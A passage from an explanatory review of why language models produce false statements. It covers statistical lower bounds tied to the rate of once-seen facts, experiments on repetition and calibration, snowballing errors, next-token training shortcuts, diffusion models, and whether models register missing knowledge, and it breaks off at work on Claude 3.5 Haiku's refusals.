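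If a training set of birthday questions has a singleton rate of 20 per cent, with 364 wrong dates for each person and δ = 0, the term 2/364 lowers the bound by only 0.5 percentage points. How far the bound falls below 20 per cent therefore depends almost entirely on N.

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Lower bound on error, any method | Upper bound on error, one calibrated method |
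|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | none (below zero) | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 18.9% | 20.0% |

The bound is no higher than zero at 10,000 examples and first rises above zero at about 330,000. At a million examples it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 per cent, and at a billion about 19 per cent, which is close to the singleton rate itself. Errors may still be common when the sample is small, but the theorem can't establish that with 99 per cent confidence.

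The last column comes from a matching result in the other direction. There is an efficient method that produces a model with δ = 0 and, with at least 99 per cent probability,

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N

where max|E| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. The method memorises every answer in the training data. For questions without an answer there, it abstains exactly as often as the text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Kalai and colleagues let it use the true abstention rates, so it is a device for the proof and not a recipe. But it shows that nobody could raise the lower bound much above the singleton rate.

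The theorem is uninformative about questions with few possible answers. If the question is which of two towns somebody was born in, there is only one wrong answer, so the term 2/min|E| alone makes the bound negative. Kalai and colleagues treat such cases with a different theorem. The definition of err also weights people by how often the training text mentions them, so if a product's users ask about obscure people more often than the text mentions them, the error rate will be higher.

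### Adding "I don't know" to the training data

Adding abstentions to the training text does not remove the lower bound on error, because the theorem allows any rate of abstention, but it does change the numbers. Suppose a million examples all contain answers and 200,000 are singletons, a singleton rate of 20 per cent. Adding a million examples of "I don't know", spread over the same questions in the same proportions, doubles N and so lowers the singleton rate to 10 per cent. But a calibrated model now abstains half the time, so the false answers, about 10 per cent of all its responses, still make up about 20 per cent of the answers it gives.

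A model could do better only if the abstentions in its training data fell on the questions that the rest of the data leaves unanswered. As the previous section explained, they don't reliably do so. To write abstentions for those questions, someone would first have to find out what the data lacks.

### Experiments with controlled repetition

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They drew each fact's number of repetitions from a Pareto distribution, in which a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely, and changed the distribution's shape to raise or lower the singleton rate.

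The first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 statements and generated as many. Every training statement listed six items from the film database IMDb (actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year). The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent as the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent. With perfect calibration, it would have had to reach nearly 100 per cent at the highest singleton rate, but miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate, and the bound allows for that.

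Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four language models (T5-small, T5-large, GPT2-medium and GPT2-large) on 10,000 invented biographies with seven attributes each, such as birth date, home town and employer. Singleton rates in the training sets ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. Here too, models trained on sets with fewer singletons hallucinated less, and they also learned faster.

They also changed miscalibration while keeping the singleton rate fixed, by repeating some of the training examples. In the bigram models, giving extra weight to about 6 per cent of the statements halved hallucination in some cases. The effect disappeared when they repeated every statement, because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged. In T5-small, with a singleton rate of 27.65 per cent, they repeated 5 per cent of the biographies ten times in the last part of training. Miscalibration rose,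 and hallucination fell by roughly 40 per cent. Errors on prompted questions, such as a named person's birthday, stayed about the same. Without the repetition, those errors kept falling slowly, but hallucination stayed higher.

Miao and Kearns' explanation is that repetition makes the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it states them more often and makes fewer uncertain statements. The model has changed what it writes about without gaining any information about the people it had not seen. They warn that it may bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong, and that too much repetition could damage its ability to learn general rules.

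The 40 per cent figure also depends on the type of model. Repetition at the end of training reduced hallucination in the two T5 models, which process the input and the output in separate parts. In the GPT-2 models, whose single-part design is closer to today's chatbots, repetition at the end increased hallucination, and repetition at the start reduced it by only 8 to 10 per cent. Repetition at both points had little or no effect in any of the four models. These results are compatible with the theory, because miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate but not necessarily the actual one. A miscalibrated model can still be wrong as often as a calibrated one, like the model that bet on a single birthday.

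All four models are tiny by current standards, and the facts were arbitrary by design, at least in the invented biographies. The experiments therefore support the link between singletons and hallucination where the premises roughly hold, but they don't show whether the premises hold for real training data.

### Are real facts arbitrary?

Some facts are systematic rather than arbitrary. A model that has learned how numbers work can judge that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the comparison, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on such facts. Many other facts are partly predictable. Someone may eat the same lunch every day, and a name may give clues to a person's nationality or age. Kalai and Vempala allow for some unevenness with a factor, r, that limits how far the probability of the most likely unseen factoid can exceed the average. But the correction term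 grows in proportion to r, so the bound becomes useless when patterns are strong.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that the original premise would make scientific discovery practically impossible. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and almost all are false, a model has almost no chance of stating a new truth. They therefore assume that some unseen statements form a "frontier", where each has a probability of being true between two limits, α and β. If the model's frontier statements have an average probability γ of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations among them is γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 1/2, the expected ratio is one discovery per hallucination.

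The main experiments used two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, trained to propose chemical formulas with given properties and edits to DNA sequences. An output counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a held-out target. For the chemical task, a singleton was a combination of elements that appeared once in the training set, which is a looser notion than a repeated fact. More singletons led to more discoveries in both fields. They also led to more hallucinations when gpt-oss-20b was tested on unseen materials from the same source as its training data.

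The singleton rate is best understood as a guide to how much of a model's output goes beyond its training data. Nearly all of that output is false for birthdays, but some of it is true in fields with learnable patterns. In those fields, a bound that counts all of it as error is too high.

### How common are singletons in web-scale data?

The 20 per cent in the example and the suggestion that half of all lunch posts are unique are only illustrations. Kalai and Vempala give general reasons to expect many singletons even in a collection that covers much of the web. Developers remove duplicates from training text. In many collections that follow a power law, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Public meeting notes are also full of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats elsewhere.

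Counting the facts that a text states only once is difficult, because a program has to recognise the same fact in different words. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) uses a simpler measure. It counts the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. It describes a long tail of information that appears "rarely or only once" and is hard for models to capture. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) applies a similar test to single sentences and allows for alternative names. But a sentence can mention Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace, so such counts will miss some facts that the text states only once. They may also overlook repetitions that use a pronoun instead of a name.

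Rare facts are easier to count in a database than in training text. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) reports that more than 4 million entities appear only once or twice in a large set of facts from Wikidata, the database associated with Wikipedia. But this figure counts entities rather than facts, and rarity in Wikidata is a poor guide to rarity in training text. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared entity counts in Wikidata with those in Dolma, an open pretraining collection, and found a correlation of only 0.29 on a logarithmic scale.

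None of these figures is a singleton rate for a real training set, so the theorem does not yet give a credible error rate for any particular chatbot. It does explain why base models should make such errors and why the rate should differ between kinds of fact.

### Calibrated text and the option of silence

The calibration premise looks reasonable for base models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that they are "remarkably calibrated" about the meaning of their answers, although training scores only their tokens. It explains this by the same kind of link between low loss and calibration. The paper used one specific measure of calibration, based on repeated sampling, so the finding supports the premise but does not test δ itself.

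But δ only compares the model's output with what writers tend to write. A model could correctly estimate that each date has a probability of 1/365 and respond "I don't know" for that reason. In the example with a singleton rate of 20 per cent and a billion training examples, suppose the text contains no abstentions. A model that answers every question covered by its data and abstains on the rest makes no errors. About 20 per cent of its responses are abstentions, compared with none in the text, so δ is about 0.20 and the lower bound falls below zero. This model counts as miscalibrated under the theorem, although most users would prefer it.

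The premise therefore holds only while something keeps the model's output close to its training text. Pretraining does this, but post-training doesn't have to, and reinforcement learning made GPT-4 less calibrated.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that if facts are arbitrary and rare, any model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. If there are a million unseen statements for every true one, then with 99 per cent probability at least 99.99 per cent of the model's novel output is false. A model that spreads its novel output over many statements produces mostly falsehoods because truths are so rare, and a model that concentrates on a few has no basis for choosing the true ones.

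In this framework, calibration leads to errors because it forces a model to make new statements, and only a model that makes none can avoid errors entirely. Das and Srivastava also tested small word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the rate of novel output closely tracked the rate of hallucination. But their judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so this was more a test for gibberish than for false statements.

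### Must every language model hallucinate?

None of this means that every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala's result is about calibrated models, and they write that it should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never states a falsehood. It can also produce sums that nobody has written down, because arithmetic isn't arbitrary. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues write that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because some questions have no findable answer, but that hallucination isn't inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

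A separate argument, from the theory of computation, is that any language model will hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, however good its data and training. Suzuki, He and Tian (2025) accept that result in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, but prove that the probability of meeting such an input can be made as small as desired, given enough training data of sufficient quality. The two results are compatible because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. For arbitrary facts, though, the requirement for enough data is hard to meet. A high singleton rate suggests that the data does not yet meet it, and until it does, a model can avoid false answers about the missing facts only by declining to answer.

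## Missing information and other causes of false output

DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" even though no fact was missing, so the singleton rate cannot explain that error. Kalai and colleagues explain both this error and the false birthdays with a more general theorem, from which they derive their bound on arbitrary facts. The theorem compares writing text with a simpler task called Is-It-Valid, in which a program labels a piece of text valid or invalid. If a calibrated model's probabilities separate valid text from errors poorly, the model will also write errors, whatever makes the separation difficult.

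### From labelling text to writing it

Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error. Half the items in the Is-It-Valid test come from the source of the training text, which is assumed to produce only texts in V. The other half are drawn uniformly at random from E. Any language model can be used as a labeller for this test by marking a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E, and invalid otherwise. Anyone who has the model's probabilities can apply this rule, so the model doesn't have to run the check itself.

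Let err be the probability that the model writes an error, and mis the share of test items that the rule mislabels. Then

err ≥ 2 × mis − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the calibration gap from the previous section. The rule can go wrong by accepting errors or by rejecting valid texts, and the proof deals with each separately.

If the rule accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The test presents the same error with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), because errors fill half the test and are all equally likely. The model therefore writes accepted errors at least twice as often as the test presents them:

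q(accepted errors) ≥ 2 × (share of the test that is accepted errors)

Now let B be all the texts that the rule rejects. The training source produces them with frequency p(B), and they are all valid, so rejected valid texts make up p(B)/2 of the test. By the definition of δ, the model gives B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. At most |V| texts in B are valid, and none has a probability above 1/|E|, so valid texts use up at most |V|/|E| of that total. The rest must fall on errors:

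q(rejected errors) ≥ p(B) − |V|/|E| − δ

Adding the two inequalities gives the theorem.

The term |V|/|E| accounts for the many true statements that the rule would reject because even a perfect model gives them a tiny probability. The term is small when errors greatly outnumber valid texts. For a model that answers prompts, |V| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and |E| becomes the smallest number of errors for any prompt.

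In the invented birthday example, X has two valid completions (the real date and "an unknown date") and 364 errors, so the threshold is 0.275 per cent. The model that matched the frequencies gave each date a probability of 0.271 per cent, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore rejects all 365 dates, including the right one, and mislabels 49.5 per cent of the test. The table shows the results of applying the theorem to all three models from that example.

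| Model in the birthday example | Items mislabelled | δ | Lower bound on error | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the frequencies | 49.5% | 0 | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Mostly abstains | 49.5% | 0.89 | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| Bets on one date, which is wrong | 49.6% | 0.90 | 8.7% | 99.0% |

All three models label items about as poorly as a coin toss, which would mislabel half of them. The bound is nearly exact for the first two models but very weak for the betting model. The theorem also treats long responses crudely. It counts a biography as an error if it contains any falsehood, so a page with one wrong date counts the same as a page with ten.

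### Why valid text can be hard to recognise

Statisticians have studied the causes of labelling errors for decades, and Kalai and colleagues use the same causes to explain errors in language models. In the extreme case, such as a stranger's birthday, there is no pattern to learn. Knowing a million other people's birthdays doesn't help a model judge whether the stranger was born on 15 June.

In other cases there is a pattern, but the model cannot represent it. Kalai and colleagues use the example of trigram models, an older type that predicts each word from only the previous two. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model gives the same probabilities after each. If it gives "her mind" a probability of h, it is wrong with probability 1 − h after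 the first sentence and h after the second. The average is 1/2 whatever h is, and more examples would not change that. A model that looked back eight words could use "She" or "He". But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10³² sequences of eight words, so a model that simply counted sequences would need an impossible amount of text.

The general result behind this example applies to questions with one correct answer among at least C choices and no option to abstain:

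err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

Here opt is the lowest mislabelling rate that any model of the given type can achieve at any threshold. For the trigram models, C is 2 and opt is 1/2, which gives an error rate of at least 1/2. The formula has no δ, so it holds for miscalibrated models too.

Letter counting is a less absolute case. The tokens that make up "DEEPSEEK" do not show its letters separately. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts one D. Assuming that the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is a better model for this task. In the *Nature* version, they suggest that poor representation may also explain invented references, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same text.

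Language models also produce false statements because their training text contains them. A base model that fits its training text well will repeat the claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains roughly as often as people wrote it. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some errors of this kind, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) also lists outdated statements as a cause.

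Some answers are too hard to compute. Kalai and colleagues consider questions of the form "What is the decryption of h?", where h is an encrypted message and the model does not have the key. If the cipher is secure, no efficient program can tell correct decryptions from incorrect ones much better than chance. Let β measure a program's advantage, from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for perfect labelling, and let M be the number of possible messages. A model whose advantage is below β then gives a false decryption with probability at least

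1 − β − 2/(M − 1) − δ

With a million possible messages, β = 0.01 and δ = 0, this is about 99 per cent. Abstaining would again make δ large, because the training text in this example always gives the decryption.

Finally, a prompt may be unlike anything common in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may lead some models to a wrong answer for this reason. A model might, for instance, answer "lead" because many texts treat lead as heavy and feathers as light.

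The causes respond to different remedies.

| Cause | Example | More data | A better model | Reasoning before answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern to learn | A stranger's birthday | Only if it includes that birthday | No | No |
| Model cannot represent the pattern | "Out of her mind" in a trigram model | No | Yes | No, because the model still sees only two words |
| Model represents the pattern badly | Letter counting | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
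| False training text | The claim about the brain | Only if it is more accurate | Not if it learns from the same text | Sometimes, if the claim conflicts with other facts |
| Computational hardness | Decryption without the key | No | No | No |
| Unfamiliar prompts | Feathers and lead | Yes, if it covers such prompts | Often | Often |

Like more data, a web search can supply a published birthday, but it may not prevent a miscount of letters. An error can also have more than one cause. Questions about the letters in "DEEPSEEK" are probably rare in training text, so unfamiliarity may contribute to the miscount, but Kalai and colleagues think the poor model matters more because reasoning models count correctly.

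### The case for not blaming word order

The trigram models fail because they use too little of the sentence as context, not because they generate it from left to right. Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that "from a purely statistical perspective, ignoring computation", writing one word at a time is unimportant, because next-word probabilities can express any distribution over documents. Their theorem treats the model only as a distribution over whole texts, so a program that wrote documents backwards, or all at once, would have the same error rate if it gave each text the same probability as the left-to-right model does.

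But "ignoring computation" leaves out a lot. The right next-word probabilities always exist, but the model has to compute them with a limited amount of work per token, and training has to find parameters that make this possible. If a user asks whether 9677 is prime and the model starts its response with "Yes" or "No", it needs the result of the whole calculation before it writes the first word. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a specific architecture can introduce additional errors, and the research on sequential commitment concerns such errors.

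### Errors that lead to more errors

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third asked whether a list of 12 flights allowed a journey between two cities. The correct answer for both of these sets was always no.

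GPT-4 began 95.67 per cent of its responses with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT 98.40 per cent. On average, GPT-4 answered 16.6 per cent of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 39.87 per cent. The models followed their wrong answers with justifications. For example, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 was not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9685. Zhang and colleagues then used a new session to ask about each false claim by itself, such as whether 9677 is divisible by 13. GPT-4 rejected 87.03 per cent of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67.37 per cent.

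Missing information is therefore a poor explanation for most of those false claims. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to snowballing, in which a model makes a mistake and then writes text consistent with it. The accuracy figures are a poor measure of the models' general ability, because every question in a set had the same correct answer and a model that leaned towards the other answer would score very badly. The recognition figures may also be too high. When the researchers checked a false claim, "no" was usually the right response, so a model that tended to say "no" would have looked good at spotting its own errors.

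Changing the prompt gives stronger evidence. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10 per cent on primes and 30 per cent on flights. The new prompt added no facts, but it let the models work on the problem before committing to an answer. Snowballing still occurred during the reasoning. ChatGPT, for example, miscounted the flights out of one city at an early step and then listed a flight that did not exist. Where GPT-4 still answered wrongly, about 95 per cent of the responses contained snowballed claims.

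The birthday example shows why a model might build on its own mistakes. Suppose that the model has drawn 14 March for X and goes on to give X's star sign. In the training text, people who wrote "14 March" had a reason for doing so, and "Pisces" was nearly always the right sign to add. But the model drew its date at random, which provides no evidence about X. The chance that X is a Pisces is still about 30 in 365, or 8 per cent. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake, which their model also made with the boxes, a self-delusion. If θ is X's real birthday and a is the date in the text, the two ways of treating the date are

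P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) P(θ), if someone who knew the birthday wrote a

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ), if the model chose a without knowing the birthday

The notation do(a) marks a as the model's own choice. The two formulas give the same predictions when the prompt already contains X's birthday, because the date in the text then adds no information. Otherwise, a model that uses the first formula for its own output treats its guess as information about X's real birthday. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos, and says cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks.

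It would be even better for the model to withdraw the date, but training text contains few retractions. Zhang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models on examples that contain a wrong solution, then an apology, then a correct solution.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models make more mistakes after seeing their own, using a task that required no outside knowledge. The prompt assigned a number to each of a set of five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its runs. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They scored each addition separately,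 so a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn did not count as a new mistake. The more errors this history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100.

Errors in the history affected larger models just as much, but did not affect models that reasoned before answering. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models could still keep a simple counter, adding 1 at each step, where they failed to keep the running total. The decay therefore depends on how hard each step is as well as how many there are.

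*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examines long factual answers and disputes the idea that hallucination is mainly a knowledge gap. On one set of questions, the smallest Qwen3 model had a false-claim rate of 63 per cent at the start of a response. The rate had a relative increase of about 14 per cent by the end, implying a final rate of about 72 per cent. The largest model's rate started at 11 per cent and had a relative increase of 153 per cent, implying a final rate of about 28 per cent. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable goes too far, because the largest model was still much more accurate at the end of a response than the smallest was at the start.

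The rise is real, but it may have causes other than snowballing. A model may state the best-known facts first and get to the obscure ones later, where it is more likely to lack information. Chakrabarti also found that a false claim made the next claim more likely to be false, by a factor of 1.08 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. This held within responses that mixed true and false claims, so differences between easy and hard topics are a less likely explanation.

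To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti compared each model's probabilities with a stronger model's during writing. Where the two differed sharply, the method reduced the probability of tokens with unusually large disagreement, while keeping the average disagreement the same. False claims in the rest of the response fell by 35 to 74 per cent across six models, which suggests that many later errors are avoidable. But the stronger model may have learned facts that the weaker one lacks, so the experiment does not fully separate snowballing from missing information.

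### When next-token training teaches a shortcut

If every token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a response of 200 tokens contains at least one error about 87 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.87. Critics of next-word prediction often use this kind of calculation. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that the calculation assumes the model has learned to predict the next token with 99 per cent accuracy. In that case, a program that checked the text and went back after a mistake might correct the response. They worry more that training may not produce an accurate predictor at all.

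The test uses a star-shaped map in which several paths of equal length lead out from a centre. The model has to write down the path to a given goal, starting from the centre. The prompt lists every link in the map, so no information is missing, and the task is easy for anyone who works backwards from the goal.

During training, however, the model predicts each point on the path from all the correct earlier points (teacher forcing). Given one point, it can find the next by looking up a single link, without considering the goal. Only the first step out of the centre requires finding the whole route. Once the model has learned the shortcut for the other points, it can learn how to find a route only from that first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan name the shortcut after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's involuntary cues.

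The researchers trained models of two designs, Transformers and Mamba, on 200,000 examples until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, the models did about as well as picking a path at random, which is right 20 per cent of the time with five paths. When given the first point of a wrong path, most of the models followed that path to its end almost every time. Even models trained from scratch could solve the task when they were trained on the answer in reverse order, from the goal to the centre. Hiding the correct earlier points during training also worked, but only on some of the easier maps.

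Here the order of the tokens clearly causes the failure, and more data of the same kind would not help. But this may not be a general limit on next-token prediction. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) attributes the failure to the way the task was constructed. It finds that training can avoid the shortcut in various ways, and that models can also learn the task without avoiding it. The failure also concerns planning, and although Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that something similar could spoil the stories a model writes, they do not show that it leads to false statements of fact.

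Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, worked out when errors should grow with text length. They measure the gap between the model's distribution and the true one by the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when the two are identical. If some setting of the model's parameters matches the true distribution exactly, the gap left after training shrinks as the training data grows, and the guaranteed limit on that gap is no higher for longer texts. If no setting matches exactly and the best one has a gap of ε², next-token training can produce a gap on the order of ε²H, where H is the number of tokens in the text. For a text of 500 tokens, the gap can therefore be hundreds of times larger than that of the best setting.

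Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can lead to compounding errors. Another method avoids this in principle but takes too much computation to be practical. Their result connects compounding errors to one of the causes in Kalai and colleagues' list, a model that cannot represent the pattern. A missing birthday is different, because a model that can represent every birthday may still lack the data to identify X's.

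### Models that do not write from left to right

If writing from left to right caused most hallucinations, models that write in another order should produce fewer. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) compared two diffusion models with left-to-right models of similar size. The most closely matched pair was Dream-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, because Dream's developers started from Qwen's parameters.

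| Model | Type | Wrong answers among short questions attempted | Accepted a non-existent thing as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Left to right | 89.06% | 94.05% |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 92.54% | 98.50% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Left to right | 85.94% | 73.35% |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 95.13% | 87.10% |

The diffusion models did worse on both measures. Guo and Tan say this is partly because the models they tested cannot change a token after filling it in. An early mistake stays, and the rest of the text has to fit around it, so errors still snowball, though in a different order. Giving the models more steps improved long answers from Dream but not from LLaDA, which in practice wrote mostly from left to right.

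The comparison is imperfect because turning Qwen into a diffusion model changed its parameters and may have damaged some of its factual knowledge. The tests also used longer blocks of text than the diffusion models had been trained on, and did not include newer methods that let such models correct individual tokens.

Results for models that describe pictures are mixed. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured the share of objects in a description that were not in the picture. The diffusion model Dream-VL had the lowest rate of the models tested, 11.69 per cent, compared with 13.99 per cent for the left-to-right Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But Dimple, another diffusion model, did substantially worse than a left-to-right model trained on the same data. Dimple's rate fell from 19.59 to 16.23 per cent when it wrote in a left-to-right style.

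The evidence does not support changing the order of writing as a cure for hallucination. A diffusion model that lacks a person's birthday still has to fill the blank with something. This follows from Kalai and colleagues' argument, since their lower bound on errors applies to any calibrated model, however it produces its text. But a model can make many more errors than this minimum if it answers before doing the necessary calculation or builds on a false statement it has already made.

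The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to. Kalai and colleagues explain why a model would give a false birth date for X in the first place, while the work on snowballing explains why a false star sign might follow. Reasoning first, or going back to correct the text, could remove the false factors of 9677 and the unsupported star sign, but neither would reveal when X was born. The views still disagree about how many errors follow from earlier ones. In long answers from large models the share may be substantial, but Chakrabarti's experiments do not establish its size.

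## Whether the model registers that it lacks the information

A model that gives a false birthday for X may not have the date stored in its parameters, or it may have the date but fail to retrieve it when asked. In either case, the model may also have an internal signal that it cannot answer, and still produce a date.

Kalai and colleagues' account of pretraining doesn't depend on the model registering that it lacks information, because a model without the information will produce false dates either way. But their account of why the errors survive later training does depend on it. They compare models to students who guess on hard exam questions when they are uncertain. Students can respond to a change in the marking only if they can tell which answers they are unsure of. Likewise, credit for "I don't know" can make a model abstain on the right questions only if something in the model differs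 between the questions it can answer and those it can't. Without that difference, the model could only abstain more often on both kinds of question. A false answer is therefore a guess, in the sense this account depends on, only if the model had some usable sign that it might be wrong.

In the birthday example, an even spread of probability over the dates shows that the model lacks the birthday. Real questions rarely produce such a clear sign, and researchers have looked for signs both in models' probabilities and in their activations, the numbers a model computes while predicting the next token.

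### Stored facts that a question fails to bring out

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts that a model has not stored from facts that it has stored but fails to retrieve. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the part of the article that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly. For the Oasis fact, these would be two questions about where Oasis played its first gig and two about which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

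GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but when they answered without reasoning first, they failed the stricter test on a quarter to a third of them. More than 70 per cent of GPT-5.2's errors were failures of retrieval. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that reasoning models had stored but failed to recall directly, and at most 20 per cent of those they had not stored.

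Rarity also hurt retrieval more than storage. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-read fifth of pages, against 99.5 per cent for the most-read fifth. But it could directly recall 63.3 per cent of the stored facts from the least-read pages, against 84.6 per cent from the most-read. A model can therefore be wrong about a rare fact even when its training supplied the information.

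The 70 per cent figure is less dramatic than it sounds because it counts facts rather than false answers, and a model that answered three of the four questions correctly still failed on that fact. Developers are also likely to favour Wikipedia when they collect training text, and it has no article on most people's birthdays or lunches. Absence matters much more in smaller models. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to store 85 per cent of the facts, compared with 23 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter version.

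Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked inside open models of up to 14 billion parameters for answers the models had failed to retrieve. In a substantial fraction of failures, they could read the first token of the correct answer from the model's middle layers, although the model then favoured another token. For most of the models, raising the correct token's final score to a level typical of successful answers made it the top-ranked token in most failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. A readable first token is therefore weak evidence that the model has the whole fact, and it doesn't show that anything in the model marked the answer as doubtful.

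### Early evidence from calibration

Much of the early evidence for such a mark comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, meaning their probabilities matched how often the options were correct. The gap δ instead measures how far probabilities differ from the frequencies in text.

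When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration became much worse, and even the largest model gave the new option too little probability. To abstain, a model needs something closer to the ability to recognise that no available answer is good enough, which is harder than weighing listed answers against each other.

Kadavath and colleagues then had each model produce an answer and estimate the probability that it was true. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50 per cent were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. The method worked well only if the prompt included worked examples. Without them, the estimates mostly stayed close to 50 per cent.

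They also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher prediction than one it can't, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The largest model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions. Without training on other tasks, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on completing stories.

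These results show that some information about likely failure was available, but they don't show that the model used it when it answered. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor may have learned which questions are hard in general. In a partial check, they compared two similarly capable models with different training data, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

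In 2023, OpenAI published results suggesting that later training made GPT-4's probabilities a less reliable guide to whether its answers were correct. On multiple-choice questions, the probability the base model gave an option closely matched how often options with that probability were correct. After reinforcement learning, the match was much worse.

A model can become less well calibrated and still have the information. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar loss of calibration in their own models after reinforcement learning, and largely repaired it on three tests by raising the temperature to 2.5. This divides all of a model's scores by 2.5 before they become probabilities, so a split of 97 to 3 per cent between two options becomes 80 to 20, and the order of the options stays the same. Reinforcement learning had therefore mostly exaggerated the differences between options in those models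 instead of scrambling them. This doesn't show that the same repair would have worked for GPT-4, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might do damage that a change of temperature can't undo.

### Familiar names and Claude's default refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the mechanism behind some refusals and errors in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", units that often respond to a recognisable concept such as a sport or a person. They traced how the features influenced each other, then tested their explanation by strengthening or weakening those features in the original model.

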